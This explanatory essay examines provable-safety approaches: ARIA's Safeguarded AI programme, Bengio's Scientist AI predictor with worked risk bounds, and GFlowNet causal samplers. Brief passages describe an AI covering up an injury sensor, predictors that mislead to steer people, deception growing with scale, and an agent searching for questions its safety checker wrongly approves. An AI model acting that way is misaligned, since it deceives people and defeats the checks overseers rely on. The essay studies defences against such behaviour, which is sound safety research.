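Suppose the child can move in any direction at up to three metres a second, and the robot needs one second to set the pan down safely. If the robot always stays more than three metres away, a running child can't reach the pan in time. This proof assumes a limit on the child's speed but nothing about what the child is thinking. However, keeping that distance stops the robot from working in a small kitchen while the child is there. It also doesn't protect against a ball thrown at the pan, so somebody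 has to decide whether the list of possible behaviours should include throwing one.

This method suits harms with physical limits but works poorly for persuasion. A person might do something harmful after reading almost any chatbot message, so a verifier that had to allow for every possible reaction would block nearly everything.

The comparison with chess is meant to show that a readable world model may be easier to get than a readable policy. Dalrymple and colleagues also point out that the axioms of Euclidean geometry are much shorter than a program that is good at proving theorems from them. Both examples are formal systems whose rules people wrote down in advance, and nobody has written down such rules for a kitchen. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that whether the world model or the policy is easier to get is an empirical question for each domain.

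### How ARIA planned to build the models

Under the 2024 thesis, AI systems would do most of the drafting. Engineers would fine-tune several copies of a frontier model. Some copies would use scientific papers, data and conversations with experts to propose changes to the world model and the specification, and people would review every change, as programmers review each other's code. Other copies would search for proofs, while a separate training process adjusted the neural network that would act in the world until a proof succeeded. Dalrymple called the whole arrangement a "gatekeeper".

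The thesis allows the AI systems that search for proofs to be far better than any person, but limits the ones that draft models to roughly human ability. This makes sense, because a checker will reject a false proof from any source, but a subtly false model will reach the robot unless a human reviewer catches it.

One task the thesis lists for the modelling assistants is learning to approximate posteriors in order to update a model on measurements. ARIA would therefore use amortized inference to help build a world model that people audit, but would not use the network itself as the world model.

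Dalrymple also tried to avoid the mistake of early AI researchers, who tried to list the kinds of things in the world and found that the lists never ended. The programme's language would be like the notation of differential equations, which lets experts describe a great many things without specifying what exists. Early applications were to come from fields with a solid scientific consensus and good measurements, where the difficulty is that "there's just a lot of moving parts". Candidates included electricity grids, supply chains and clinical trials.

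In February 2025, Innovate UK Business Connect advertised £14.2m for software teams to build the platform and the tools for using it (*ARIA*, 2025). By April, nine teams across the UK were working on safety guarantees for particular applications (University of Oxford, *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI*, 2025).

### The change of course

ARIA had planned to give £18m to a single non-profit organisation for the machine-learning work, but it cancelled the competition for that money in November 2025. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that frontier models had improved faster than expected and would probably acquire most of the necessary skills without the programme's help. The money went to the toolkit instead. Nora Ammann succeeded Dalrymple as director and wrote the second version of the thesis in May 2026. In it she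 explains that ARIA also changed the programme because early international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, and that it would concentrate on making society more resilient.

ARIA also cancelled the planned second phase of applications in physical industries and moved its demonstrations to cybersecurity, although the first-phase teams could finish their projects. That phase would have been the programme's main test of audited models outside computing.

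Version 2.0 keeps the common modelling language but makes it more ambitious, with one framework that should represent differential equations, Markov processes, circuits and neural networks. It should also handle both probabilities and sets of possibilities with no probabilities assigned. Ammann compares the hoped-for result to the 1970 relational model, which became the basis of most business databases. The tools for human reviewers have also become more important. As AI takes over the proofs, trust depends increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, so the software should show reviewers edge cases, counterexamples and assumptions they may have missed.

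For climate science, epidemiology and economics, the new thesis suggests checking models for consistency more than correctness. These checks are useful because a large model can easily contradict itself. But two epidemic models can each be consistent and still imply opposite policies on closing schools. A safety guarantee needs a model that doesn't understate the danger, and a consistency check can't establish that. Ammann doesn't claim that it can, and says certified autonomy isn't the goal in these fields.

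By late 2026 the programme had produced more groundwork than world models. ARIA funded 22 theory projects, which are meant to jointly produce a single, dissertation-length definition of the languages. ARIA's *Funded projects* still described that definition as an intention in September 2026, when at least seven of the projects had closed. A team studying pharmaceutical supply chains did the most concrete work on a physical domain. It interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built a library of mathematical models and identified promising uses. The team was still developing products with industrial partners, and ARIA reported no controller running under a safety guarantee. Eight cybersecurity projects share £22m and have goals ranging from containing AI agents to protecting the code on Android phones.

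### Cheap proofs and expensive models

The standard complaint about formal methods used to be that they took too much work. Ammann recalls in SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* that verifying the 9,300 lines of code in seL4, the small core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years. AI is changing this quickly. Tegmark (2025) reports in *Provably Safe AI* that AI systems asked to write code and prove it correct succeeded on 82 per cent of tasks in the language Dafny, 44 per cent in Rust and 27 per cent in Lean.

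Ammann gives two more examples in SoTA Letters. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that writes its proofs in Lean, matched a silver medallist's score at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. In 2026, a team at the Lean FRO, which develops Lean, used general-purpose AI to translate zlib, a compression library found in virtually every computer, into Lean and prove that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original data. Both results fit Tegmark and Omohundro's prediction that AI would make proofs far quicker to find.

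Neither project had to model anything in the physical world. The Olympiad problems and the zlib property could both be stated exactly, and a checker could tell whether each proof was valid. No program can verify an equation describing how a frightened child runs in this way, because the equation is a premise of the safety proof.

Computer systems are a favourable middle case. In *Full-stack verification is the new trend*, Fonseca mentions a start-up that is formalizing PTX, an instruction language for Nvidia's chips, to prove programs for those chips correct. The formalization is a kind of world model, but it describes a product whose makers decided how it should behave. This is a good reason for ARIA to begin with cybersecurity, but also for not treating success there as evidence that the approach would work in hospitals or households.

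AI can draft models of hospitals too, which may save a lot of work, but people still have to audit the drafts. If a hospital model contains 10,000 equations and an expert can check ten an hour, the audit takes 1,000 hours, or about six months of full-time work, even if the proofs take an afternoon. Better reviewing tools could shorten the audit, and ARIA is right to fund them. Ammann concedes in the same letter that getting specifications and assumptions right for a real system "remains genuinely hard".

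### Domains that nobody can write down

The main objection is that open-ended domains can't be modelled by hand. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) collects several versions of this objection, including the view that hard guarantees are impossible for fallible systems in unpredictable, unknown environments. It also quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who suspects that a provably safe general AI would need too much computation for anyone to build, and adds that a revision of physics might make the proof irrelevant.

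Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model should include its own uncertainty, so that a less certain model yields a weaker guarantee. This avoids overstating the guarantee, but may leave it too weak to use. They also suggest verifying a system for a short period and then checking it again. If the model has a one in a thousand chance of being wrong at each step, the guarantee is 99 per cent over ten steps and 37 per cent over a thousand. A hundred ten-step periods in a row also reduce it to 37 per cent, unless the checks between them detect when the model has gone wrong.

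Their second reply is that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and a formal model at least makes them explicit. That is true and a strong answer to anyone who prefers testing alone. But it doesn't show that people can write down enough of those beliefs to cover a household.

The boldest reply is that the worst scenarios involve AI systems that carry out complicated plans reliably in the real world, so if such systems are possible, sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible too. One weakness of this argument is that an agent can succeed by correcting its mistakes as it goes, without having predicted much in advance. Another is that it doesn't establish what form the accurate model would take. The model could exist only in the weights of a neural network, in which case the argument supports a learned predictor at least as well as an audited model.

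## The case for a learned Bayesian predictor

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, thinks a neural network can serve as the world model if engineers train it to approximate Bayesian reasoning rather than to imitate or please people. He is developing the idea with colleagues at LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal. They want a system that can estimate the risk of almost any action someone can describe in words, even in settings whose rules nobody has written down, such as a household.

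In their 2025 proposal for a "Scientist AI", Bengio and colleagues point out that the equations of physics are short, but working out a molecule's properties from them exactly is infeasible. Neural networks are good at producing fast approximate answers in such cases. This argument resembles the comparison with chess that Dalrymple and colleagues make. It is a strong argument for using a network to draw conclusions from a world model, but a weaker one for using a network *as* the world model, because the equations are themselves an explicit model.

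Another argument for a learned Bayesian predictor is that it should be less prone to overconfidence. When several explanations fit the data equally well, ordinary training lets a network settle on any one of them, even if another predicts disaster. Training the network to approximate the Bayesian posterior teaches it to give weight to all of them. Bengio and colleagues also expect more computing power to bring such a network closer to the correct probabilities. By contrast, they cite evidence that current language models become more prone to deception as developers scale them up.

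What the network should learn has changed over time. In the 2024 design, it would learn a posterior over complete theories, which a verifier would use to calculate an upper limit on the probability of harm. The February 2025 design had two components, one to generate theories and the other to answer questions. The 2026 design has a single Predictor that assigns probabilities to statements, assisted by an Explainer that suggests which statements to consider. The later designs cover far more of the world, but they make the 2024 limit harder to calculate.

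### Choosing a cautious theory

In the 2024 paper by Bengio and colleagues, developers need only data that carries information about harm, not a written safety constraint. The posterior can then assign probability to several interpretations of "harm".

Suppose the household robot proposes to carry the pan, and three theories remain in contention.

| Theory | Posterior | Chance of injury | Product |
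|---|---|---|---|
| Everything works normally | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| The floor is slick | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.016 |
| The robot's gripper is failing | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.018 |

The products add up to 0.035, which is the posterior predictive chance of injury. If the floor is slick, the actual chance is almost six times this average.

Proposition 3.3 of the paper offers a more cautious figure. It assumes that the observations are independent draws from one source, that the theories are distinct and can be listed, and that the true theory τ* has a prior above zero. Under these conditions, the true theory eventually has the highest posterior and keeps it. Write h(τ) for the chance of harm under theory τ. The verifier picks the theory τ̃ with the largest product of posterior and harm, and then

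P(τ* | D) · h(τ̃) ≥ P(τ̃ | D) · h(τ̃) ≥ P(τ* | D) · h(τ*)

The left-hand inequality holds because the true theory has the highest posterior, and the right-hand one holds because τ̃ has the largest product. Dividing by P(τ* | D) gives h(τ̃) ≥ h(τ*), so the chance of harm under the chosen theory is at least the true chance. In the table, the failing gripper has the largest product, so the verifier would use 0.90.

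The proof doesn't establish how many observations are enough. Once the true theory has the highest posterior, a verifier could read the exact risk from that theory and wouldn't need a cautious choice. Caution is useful before that point, but the proposition gives no guarantee there. If the robot has enough data, its true risk is 0.001 and the bound of 0.90 is 900 times too high. Otherwise, 0.90 may be a sensible figure, but it isn't guaranteed to bound the risk.

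### A bound that holds for a whole run

A robot's observations are rarely independent, because what it does now affects what it sees next. Bengio and colleagues handle this harder case using the fact that the true theory's posterior probability is unlikely ever to fall far below its prior.

To see why, let W be one divided by the posterior of the true theory, so that W is large when the evidence has misled the robot. In the earlier example with two kinds of floor, the prior for a slick floor is 10 per cent. Suppose the floor is slick, so W starts at 10. On the next crossing the robot slips with probability 0.2, which raises the posterior for a slick floor to about 96 per cent and lowers W to 1.045. With probability 0.8 it doesn't slip, the posterior falls to about 8 per cent, and W rises to about 12.24. The expected value of W after the crossing is 0.2 × 1.045 + 0.8 × 12.24, which is 10,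 the same as before.

This is no coincidence. When an observation z arrives, Bayes' rule multiplies W by

Σ P(τ | D) · P(z | τ, D) / P(z | τ*, D)

where the sum runs over all theories τ. To find the expected value of this factor, one weights each z by its true probability, P(z | τ*, D), which cancels the denominator. What remains is a sum of predicted probabilities, which can't exceed one. W therefore never rises on average. A quantity that is never negative and never rises on average has a chance of at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value, a result known as Ville's inequality. This gives Proposition 4.2: with probability at least 1 − δ,

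P(τ* | data up to time t) ≥ δ · P(τ*) at every time t

If the true theory has a prior of 0.1, for example, there is at most a 10 per cent chance that its posterior ever drops below 0.01.

The verifier can use this to decide which theories to consider. It ranks them from most to least probable and keeps a theory if its posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that theory and all those above it. It then uses the highest harm estimate among those it keeps. Proposition 4.5 states that if α is below δ · P(τ*), then with probability at least 1 − δ this estimate is at least as high as the true probability of harm, at all times and for all actions. This follows because the combined posterior can't exceed one, so the verifier keeps every theory with a posterior of at least α. By Proposition 4.2, the true theory is always among them with probability at least 1 − δ.

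At α = 0.05, the verifier keeps the slick-floor theory, because 0.08 is more than 0.05 × 0.98, but drops the failing-gripper theory, because 0.02 is less than 0.05 × 1. The resulting bound is 0.20. At α = 0.01, the verifier keeps all three theories, and the bound rises to 0.90.

The two bounds differ greatly in reliability. Each guarantee fails if the true theory drops out of the set at any point in the robot's run. If the true theory had a prior of 0.1, this may happen about 10 per cent of the time for α = 0.01 and about half the time for α = 0.05, which gives the more convenient bound of 0.20. The paper's Proposition 4.3 avoids choosing a set of theories by dividing the largest product in the table by δ · P(τ*). With δ = 0.1 this gives 0.018 / 0.01 = 1.8, which is useless as a bound because no probability exceeds 1.

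Nobody knows the prior of the true theory, because nobody knows which theory is true. The prior is also likely to be tiny if the language of theories is rich. The 2025 proposal uses a prior that halves with every extra bit of description. A theory of 100 bits, about the length of a dozen typed characters, would have a prior of roughly 10⁻³⁰, and a guarantee with a 10 per cent failure rate would need α below 10⁻³¹. The 2024 paper gives a formula for the maximum number of theories the verifier can keep. If the leading theory has a posterior of 0.9, the limit is 11 theories when α = 0.01, but around 10³⁰ when α is about 10⁻³¹.

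Some of those theories would probably classify anything the robot could do as harmful. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that simple theories can fit an arbitrarily large dataset and still classify harmless actions as harmful. They suggest that a mentor could help by demonstrating safe behaviour, but they list the problem as open.

The cautious rule does have one advantage over averaging. Suppose a sensor records injuries in the kitchen and the robot could cover it up. One theory defines harm as a child being hurt, and another defines it as the sensor recording that a child is hurt. As long as the sensor works, both predict the same data, so more data doesn't change their relative probability. With a small enough α, the verifier probably keeps both. If the first theory treats covering the sensor as harmful, the verifier can block the robot's first attempt without having seen one before.

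### The exploding bandits

Bengio and colleagues tested these rules on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm has a known list of ten features, each present or absent. A hidden list determines which of the ten features pay, so there are 1,024 candidate theories. An arm's payout is the number of paying features it has, plus random noise. If a payout exceeds a certain level, the machine explodes and the episode ends. This imitates a business in which profit conflicts with safety. An episode lasts at most 25 turns, and the agent tends to choose arms it expects to pay well.

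A guardrail blocks any arm whose estimated chance of an explosion is above a limit. The experiment compared guardrails based on Propositions 3.3 and 4.5 with one that used the posterior average and one that was given the true theory. Each guardrail ran for 10,000 episodes.

The average worked well under strict limits, with no explosions, but allowed many under looser ones. A loose limit is dangerous even for the cheating guardrail, because a 10 per cent risk on every turn gives about a 93 per cent chance of an explosion within 25 turns. With α close to zero, the guardrail from Proposition 4.5 blocked almost everything, so the agent was safe but earned little. With α close to one, it blocked very little and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it performed much like the average, sometimes with both more explosions and lower earnings. The guardrail from Proposition 3.3 was about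 as conservative as the strictest versions of the Proposition 4.5 guardrail, although the experiment broke its assumption of independent data.

A separate test measured how often the bound from Proposition 4.5 was at least as high as the true risk. All 1,024 theories start with equal probability, so the proposition gives no guarantee unless α is below about 0.001. For larger values of α, the bound held much more often than the proposition required, but mostly for fairly safe arms. When the true chance of an explosion was 50 per cent and α was large, the bound usually underestimated it. A verifier needs the bound to be more reliable for dangerous arms than for safe ones, because overestimating the risk of a safe arm costs some money, while underestimating the risk of a dangerous one ends the episode.

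The experiment shows the trade-off clearly but does not show that the cautious rule beats the average. It also does not test a learned predictor, because with only 1,024 theories a computer can calculate the exact posterior without using a neural network to approximate it.

### A theory generator and an inference machine

The 2025 Scientist AI was meant to work at a scale where exact calculation is impossible. One network generates causal theories, each with a probability close to its posterior probability, much as the sampler of Deleu and colleagues did for causal graphs. A second network, the "inference machine", learns to answer questions by training on artificial examples generated from these theories. Engineers can keep generating examples, so Bengio and colleagues argue that only computing power limits how closely the second network matches its target. Real data still limit how informative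 that target is about the world.

Bengio and colleagues use theoretical results on training losses to argue that the approximation will converge. If the network reaches the lowest possible loss, its answers are exactly the desired probabilities. No real network reaches that loss, and they describe two kinds of error that can result. The generator may find a good family of theories but get the details slightly wrong, for which they propose error margins. It may also miss a family altogether, so they would give the system every theory that human scientists have already proposed. This is sensible, but it doesn't help with a hazard that no scientist has described.

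Limited computing power also introduces a bias. The system may have to use the inference machine to estimate how well each theory explains the data, and the machine will tend to underrate theories that take a lot of computation to work through. Bengio and colleagues regard this as natural, since chemists also use approximations when quantum mechanics is too hard to apply. The bias is more worrying in a safety check. The theory that steam from the pan will condense on the cold tiles might get too little weight because the network can't compute its implications, even though the evidence supports the theory.

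People could read the generated theories, but often not the reasoning behind a particular answer. A user could keep asking for more detailed explanations. Bengio and colleagues compare the inference machine to a physicist who can write down the laws of fluids but still judges moving water by an intuition they can't easily explain. The comparison is fair, but a safety engineer wouldn't accept that intuition as proof.

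In the short term, they would fine-tune an existing language model to estimate and explain risks, and use it to screen the actions of other AI systems. The full design would require training a new model from scratch so that it doesn't inherit human goals from text. They acknowledge that researchers have applied the methods for generating theories only to short theories in narrow domains, using networks much smaller than frontier models.

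### Statements instead of theories

In the 2026 design, the Predictor takes a context x and a statement y and returns a probability, Q(y | x). A statement is anything with a definite truth value, such as "the kitchen floor was slick at noon on 3 May". There are infinitely many statements, so nobody could write out a causal model as a list of equations. Bengio and colleagues therefore treat a causal model as a program that takes a statement and returns its direct causes, along with a function that computes whether the statement is true from those causes and random noise.

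These programs define the correct answer for the Predictor, which doesn't store or run them. The correct answer is the probability of y given x after updating a prior over all such programs on the training data. Bengio and colleagues call this probability Pₙ, where n is the number of observations. They require a training loss J that is never negative and is zero only when Q equals Pₙ on every permitted question, but they leave the choice of loss open. Explicit causal models therefore help define what the network should learn, but no one can extract one from the network and inspect it.

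The training data must first be prepared to stop the network from repeating whatever people often say. If somebody writes on a forum that wet tiles are safe for robots, the data should record that this person made the claim on a certain date. Whether wet tiles *are* safe is a separate statement whose truth the Predictor has to infer. Only direct measurements, program outputs and proven results are recorded as facts. Bengio and colleagues expect training to favour learning a fact about tiles over imitating forum posts one by one, because one fact can explain many posts and accident reports at once.

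When a question involves someone's claim, the Explainer must propose, as one of its statements, that the claim is true. During training, this teaches the Predictor to estimate the probability of facts that the data never state directly. In use, the Explainer might respond to a question about the pan by proposing "the floor is slick" and "the child is in the kitchen". The Predictor assigns each statement a probability, the system randomly marks each one true or false according to those probabilities, and the Predictor estimates the chance of injury given the results. The system repeats the draw and the estimate, then returns the average.

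Bengio and colleagues want the Predictor to avoid being confident when the ideal posterior Pₙ isn't, a property they call *epistemic caution*. For a small number ρ, the Predictor fails on a question if it gives a probability below ρ/2 when Pₙ is above ρ, or a probability above 1 − ρ/2 when Pₙ is below 1 − ρ. It is epistemically cautious if, for every such ρ, the share of questions it fails on in actual use shrinks to zero as training continues.

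The kitchen robot's limit is one in 100,000, and the network returned 0.000004. With ρ set to 0.00001, this answer is a failure if the ideal posterior is above the limit, which is when the checker wrongly lets the robot proceed. But the proof of epistemic caution assumes that the Predictor converges to Pₙ on the questions it meets in use. The property also concerns the share of questions on which the Predictor fails, so some rare questions may still get dangerously confident answers at any stage of training, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge. An AI agent that searches for actions the checker will approve could find those questions, and such adversarial questions are outside the scope of the 2026 paper.

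### The bound on dangerous predictors

The paper's main safety result, Theorem 5.26, addresses the separate worry that a network might learn to give misleading answers that steer people towards some outcome, even though nobody trained it to do so. The proposed defence starts with a training process that never rewards the Predictor for what happens after somebody uses its answers.

A toy example shows what this rule is meant to achieve. A point moves left or right at random, and the published prediction shifts the odds. Since the two directions are mirror images, a predictor that treats them alike can't push the point towards +5 from every starting position, because it would have to push equally hard towards −5 from the mirrored positions. It could still push the point towards zero, which is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues require this symmetry of the training process, because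 a partly trained network will seldom have it.

In use, a guardrail compares the predicted odds of a specified harm if the system releases an answer with the odds if it withholds it, and blocks the answer if the increase is too large. A predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind this guardrail would still raise the odds of the harm by more than a set amount in total. The theorem then sorts all possible predictors into bands with similar training loss and states that, at every step of training,

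probability that the predictor is dangerous ≤ C × R

R is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band under random initialization, and C is the largest factor by which training raises that fraction within a band. If at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous in each band, and training raises this by no more than a thousandfold, the chance of ending up with a dangerous one is at most one in a million. The proof multiplies C by R and sums over the bands, so the bound depends on how small C and R are.

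Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious manipulation requires many errors that fit together. In their example, a chatbot gradually harms 100 users, and the guardrail must misjudge 100 messages to each user. If each error had a 1 per cent chance and all were independent, the probability of making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They call this figure illustrative, and it deserves little weight because a single flaw in the network, such as classifying a certain kind of flattery as harmless, could cause all 10,000 errors. They also acknowledge in an appendix that dangerous predictors may be much less rare if the relevant errors lie in directions that the training loss barely affects.

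The argument that C is small depends on the training rule. Because the rule doesn't reward predictors for consequences, training could favour dangerous ones only by accident. A small C is therefore plausible, but Bengio and colleagues assume a bound on C rather than derive one. Neither C nor R can be computed directly in practice. Researchers could test the claim that R is small by searching for dangerous predictors with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim, but a search that found none wouldn't establish it. The paper also gives a simpler result that doesn't need the assumption about C, but it applies only in the limit of unlimited training.

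Even if both numbers are small, the theorem doesn't cover the accident with the pan, because it concerns only harms that require coordinated or very large errors. It explicitly excludes mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, yet a child can get burned because the network made one moderate mistake about one floor. The theorem also measures danger by the ideal posterior, Pₙ, so a hazard to which Pₙ assigns too little probability doesn't count. Bengio and colleagues also assume that the guardrail would be safe enough if it used Pₙ itself. This isn't guaranteed, since a thousand individually acceptable risks can add up to an unacceptable one.

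The 2026 paper's claims about accuracy hold only in the limit, with no correction for finite data or computing power. The paper specifies what the data-preparation stage must achieve but gives no finished algorithm for it. It reports no experiments but suggests some for future work, such as fine-tuning an existing language model on prepared data and comparing its safety and reasoning with those of an ordinary model. The paper is therefore mainly an argument that a well-trained predictor would not have hidden goals.

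### Asking about one theory at a time

The cautious bound from 2024 is the highest harm estimate from a set of theories, and a predictor's average doesn't show the separate estimates. If the limit were 5 per cent, a guardrail using the average would let the robot carry the pan, while one using the cautious bound would stop it at either value of α.

Averaging has a good justification. If the prior is right, an injury will occur in about 3.5 per cent of kitchens with this evidence when the robot carries the pan once. A company with a million robots might reasonably plan around that figure. But the average doesn't limit the risk under the theory that is true of *this* kitchen, which the 2024 bound was meant to do. The 2026 theorem instead limits harm as calculated from the posterior.

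Bengio and colleagues note in the 2025 proposal that the inference machine averages over theories unless it is asked to assume a particular one, so asking about each theory in turn may recover the estimates. A verifier could then apply the 2024 rule to the answers. This could work well for a machine with a short list of known faults.

But the rule is sensitive to errors near the cut-off. Suppose the network gives the failing gripper a probability of 0.9 per cent instead of 2 per cent. The average falls from about 3.5 to 2.5 per cent, but at α = 0.01 the verifier drops the gripper theory, which lowers the bound from 0.90 to 0.20. Lowering α could guard against this if we knew how large the network's errors were.

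The verifier also needs a source of theories. The Explainer proposes statements that help explain a question, which is a different task from finding the most alarming theory that is still plausible. In 2024, Bengio and colleagues listed that search as an open problem and warned that approximating the set of theories the verifier should keep is much harder than approximating the posterior.

Complete theories would be difficult to put into a question anyway. In the 2026 design, each causal model has a truth value, but the basic language for questions doesn't include causal models, though Bengio and colleagues say it could be extended to include them. Questions also have a maximum length, which would rule out a long program describing the whole world. In practice, a verifier would have to assume a partial statement, such as "the floor is slick", and the answer would again be an average over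 everything the statement leaves open.

That average can hide a serious risk. Ignoring the gripper, suppose the 8 per cent probability of a slick floor consists of 1.5 per cent for a slick floor with worn wheels, where the chance of injury is 0.90, and 6.5 per cent for a slick floor with good wheels, where it is about 0.04. The predictor correctly gives 0.20 as the chance of injury on a slick floor. At α = 0.01, the cautious rule should count the worn wheels separately and return 0.90, but the verifier will do so only if it queries that case. The 2024 paper called for bounds that need only partial theories, and the 2026 theorem doesn't provide such a bound.

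Very improbable theories cause a further problem. The probability of harm given a theory is the joint probability of harm and the theory, divided by the probability of the theory. When the theory's probability is close to zero, small numerical errors can make the result meaningless, and when it is exactly zero, any answer satisfies the training loss. The 2025 proposal therefore recommends rejecting questions whose premise is too unlikely. This is a sensible defence against contradictory questions, and it wouldn't affect a theory with a probability of 2 per cent. But if the true theory has a tiny prior, the 2024 guarantee requires a tiny α, and the verifier then needs answers about theories that this rule would reject.

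## The case for neural samplers over symbolic hypotheses

The cautious rule from 2024 needs a list of separate hypotheses, but a learned predictor supplies only averages over them. A neural sampler can supply the list because it draws each hypothesis as an explicit object, such as a causal graph, a set of equations or a program. The network can stay opaque because a verifier can calculate the chance of injury under a hypothesis without using the network's weights.

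Dalrymple and colleagues suggested this hybrid in their 2024 paper. They cite work that uses generative flow networks (GFlowNets) to sample structured causal models, and probabilistic programming methods that revise a population of candidate programs as data arrive. They expect both methods to approach the exact posterior as computing power grows, and note that engineers could combine them.

### How a flow network learns to sample

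The sampler of Deleu and colleagues builds a graph by adding one arrow at a time. It has to be trained to produce each finished graph G with probability proportional to the score R(G) = P(G) · P(D | G), the prior times the likelihood.

We can picture each graph as a tank of water, with a pipe to every graph that adds one arrow to it and a drain that represents stopping. Water enters at the graph with no arrows. If the amount that drains from each tank equals that graph's score, the probability that a drop leaves through a given tank's drain is proportional to that graph's score, as Bayes' rule requires.

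Let P(stop | G) be the fraction of the water in G that drains there. The total passing through G must then be R(G) / P(stop | G). Now take a graph G′ that has one more arrow than G. Let P(G′ | G) be the fraction of G's water that flows on to G′, and let P_B(G | G′) be the fraction of the water in G′ that came from G. The flow in the pipe between them must be the same whether one calculates it from the upper tank or the lower one. This gives the training condition, known as detailed balance:

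R(G′) · P_B(G | G′) · P(stop | G) = R(G) · P(G′ | G) · P(stop | G′)

The designers can fix P_B in advance, for example by having equal amounts arrive through every pipe. The network learns the other probabilities. Its loss is the squared logarithm of the ratio of the left side to the right, which is zero when the two sides are equal.

### A three-variable graph by hand

There are 25 possible causal graphs for the three variables steam, wet tiles and a slip. One has no arrows, six have one, twelve have two and six have three. To keep the arithmetic short, this example assumes the prior allows only two arrows, from steam to wet tiles and from wet tiles to a slip, which leaves four graphs. The scores below are invented.

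| Graph | Score | Water passing through | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| No arrows | 1 | 10 | Stop 0.1; add steam → tiles 0.4; add tiles → slip 0.5 |
| Steam → tiles | 1 | 4 | Stop 0.25; add tiles → slip 0.75 |
| Tiles → slip | 2 | 5 | Stop 0.4; add steam → tiles 0.6 |
| Both arrows | 6 | 6 | Stop 1 |

We fill in the third column from the bottom up. The graph with both arrows needs 6 units, 3 from each of the graphs above it. The graph with only the steam arrow therefore needs 4 units, 3 to pass on and 1 to drain. The other one-arrow graph needs 3 + 2 = 5, and the empty graph needs 4 + 5 + 1 = 10.

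A sampler that follows the last column reaches the full graph by two routes, with probability 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6. This is the correct posterior probability, because the full graph's score is 6 out of a total of 10. The training condition also holds. For the step from "steam → tiles" to the full graph, the left side is 6 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.75 and the right side is 1 × 0.75 × 1 = 0.75.

Training uses only the ratio of the scores of two neighbouring graphs, so it doesn't need the total of 10, which is the denominator in Bayes' rule. Under the usual choice of priors, the ratio takes little computation, because a new arrow changes only the part of the score that belongs to the variable it points to. With realistic numbers of variables, the table is too large to fill in, so the network has to learn from the graphs it visits and generalize to the rest.

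### Tests against exact posteriors

Deleu and colleagues tested their sampler on five variables, few enough for a computer to score all 29,281 possible graphs and calculate the exact posterior. The sampler's probabilities for individual arrows and for longer causal paths correlated strongly with the exact ones across 20 simulated datasets of 100 observations each. It was competitive with Markov chain Monte Carlo and other established methods on both 20 and 50 variables, but its results varied more on 50. Deleu and colleagues attribute this partly to the network not fitting its training condition closely enough.

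Real data were harder for the sampler. On 853 measurements of 11 proteins in human immune cells, its graphs needed an average of about 23 changes to match a reference graph that biologists had proposed. The reference has 17 arrows, so a graph with no arrows would have needed only 17 changes. The rival methods needed between 18 and 23, so the sampler probably wasn't the main problem. All the methods may have had too little data, and the reference graph may be incomplete.

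A larger protein dataset of 5,400 measurements, including data from experimental interventions, gives a better test of the sampler itself. Other researchers had calculated the exact posterior probability of each arrow, which scored 0.816 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect agreement with the reference. The sampler scored 0.700. Deleu and colleagues found that training gets harder as the dataset grows, because the posterior concentrates on a few graphs and a single arrow can change a graph's score enormously. This is awkward for safety, since engineers would want to give the system as much data as possible.

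A graph alone is also not enough for a verifier. It may show that steam wets the tiles, but not how much steam it takes or how slippery the tiles become. *Joint Bayesian Inference of Graphical Structure and Parameters* (Deleu, Nishikawa-Toomey and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to these quantities, with a sampler that first builds the graph and then draws the numbers in its equations. On five variables, its arrow probabilities had a correlation of 0.998 with the exact ones and a typical error of about 0.02. The best competing method had a correlation of 0.82 and an error of about 0.2.

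On 20 variables there was no exact answer to compare with, so they checked whether the sampler drew higher-scoring theories proportionately more often. It did, which suggests the approximation is accurate, "*at least* around the modes it captures", where a mode is a cluster of probable theories. On 4,200 protein measurements the match was worse, and the sampler underestimated the probability of the theories it drew. The match improved when they cut the dataset to 100 measurements, consistent with the problem found in 2022. In the largest test, on 61 genes, the sampler predicted unseen data much better than two Markov chain methods did.

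In the larger tests, the equations in each sampled theory were small neural networks, and a theory with 20 variables had 2,220 parameters. A verifier can still take such a theory as input, and a small network is easier to analyse than a huge one, but a person could read only the theory's graph.

### Larger graphs, but fewer samplers

Both GFlowNet samplers learn the posterior for a single dataset, so a household robot would need to retrain, or at least update, its sampler whenever new data arrived. Other researchers amortize across datasets too, by training a network on data from many artificial causal models so that it can infer a graph from a new dataset in one pass.

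These networks now handle far more variables. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CauScale*, trained one on graphs with up to 500 variables and ran it on graphs with up to 1,000. Its average precision in finding arrows was 99.6 per cent on data like its training data and 84.4 per cent on unfamiliar data. But it outputs a separate probability for each possible arrow, and nothing prevents the arrows from forming a loop.

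A table like this leaves out how the arrows depend on each other, so it isn't a posterior over graphs. Dhir, Ashman and colleagues (2024) show this with two variables in *A Meta-Learning Approach to Bayesian Causal Discovery*. They generated data in which either X causes Y or Y causes X, and the data can't reveal which, so the correct posterior gives each graph a probability of one half. AVICI, an earlier network that gives each arrow its own probability, can correctly give each about 50 per cent, but drawing the arrows separately ignores that exactly one of them exists. In the test, 32 per cent of its graphs had no arrow and 19 per cent had arrows in both directions. A verifier would have spent about half its time on theories that the data or the rules of causal graphs exclude.

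Dhir and colleagues built a network that samples whole graphs instead. It samples an order for the variables, then allows arrows only from earlier variables to later ones, so a loop can't form. In the same test, 99 per cent of its graphs had exactly one arrow, and the two directions were almost equally common. Their larger tests used 20 variables, far fewer than 1,000.

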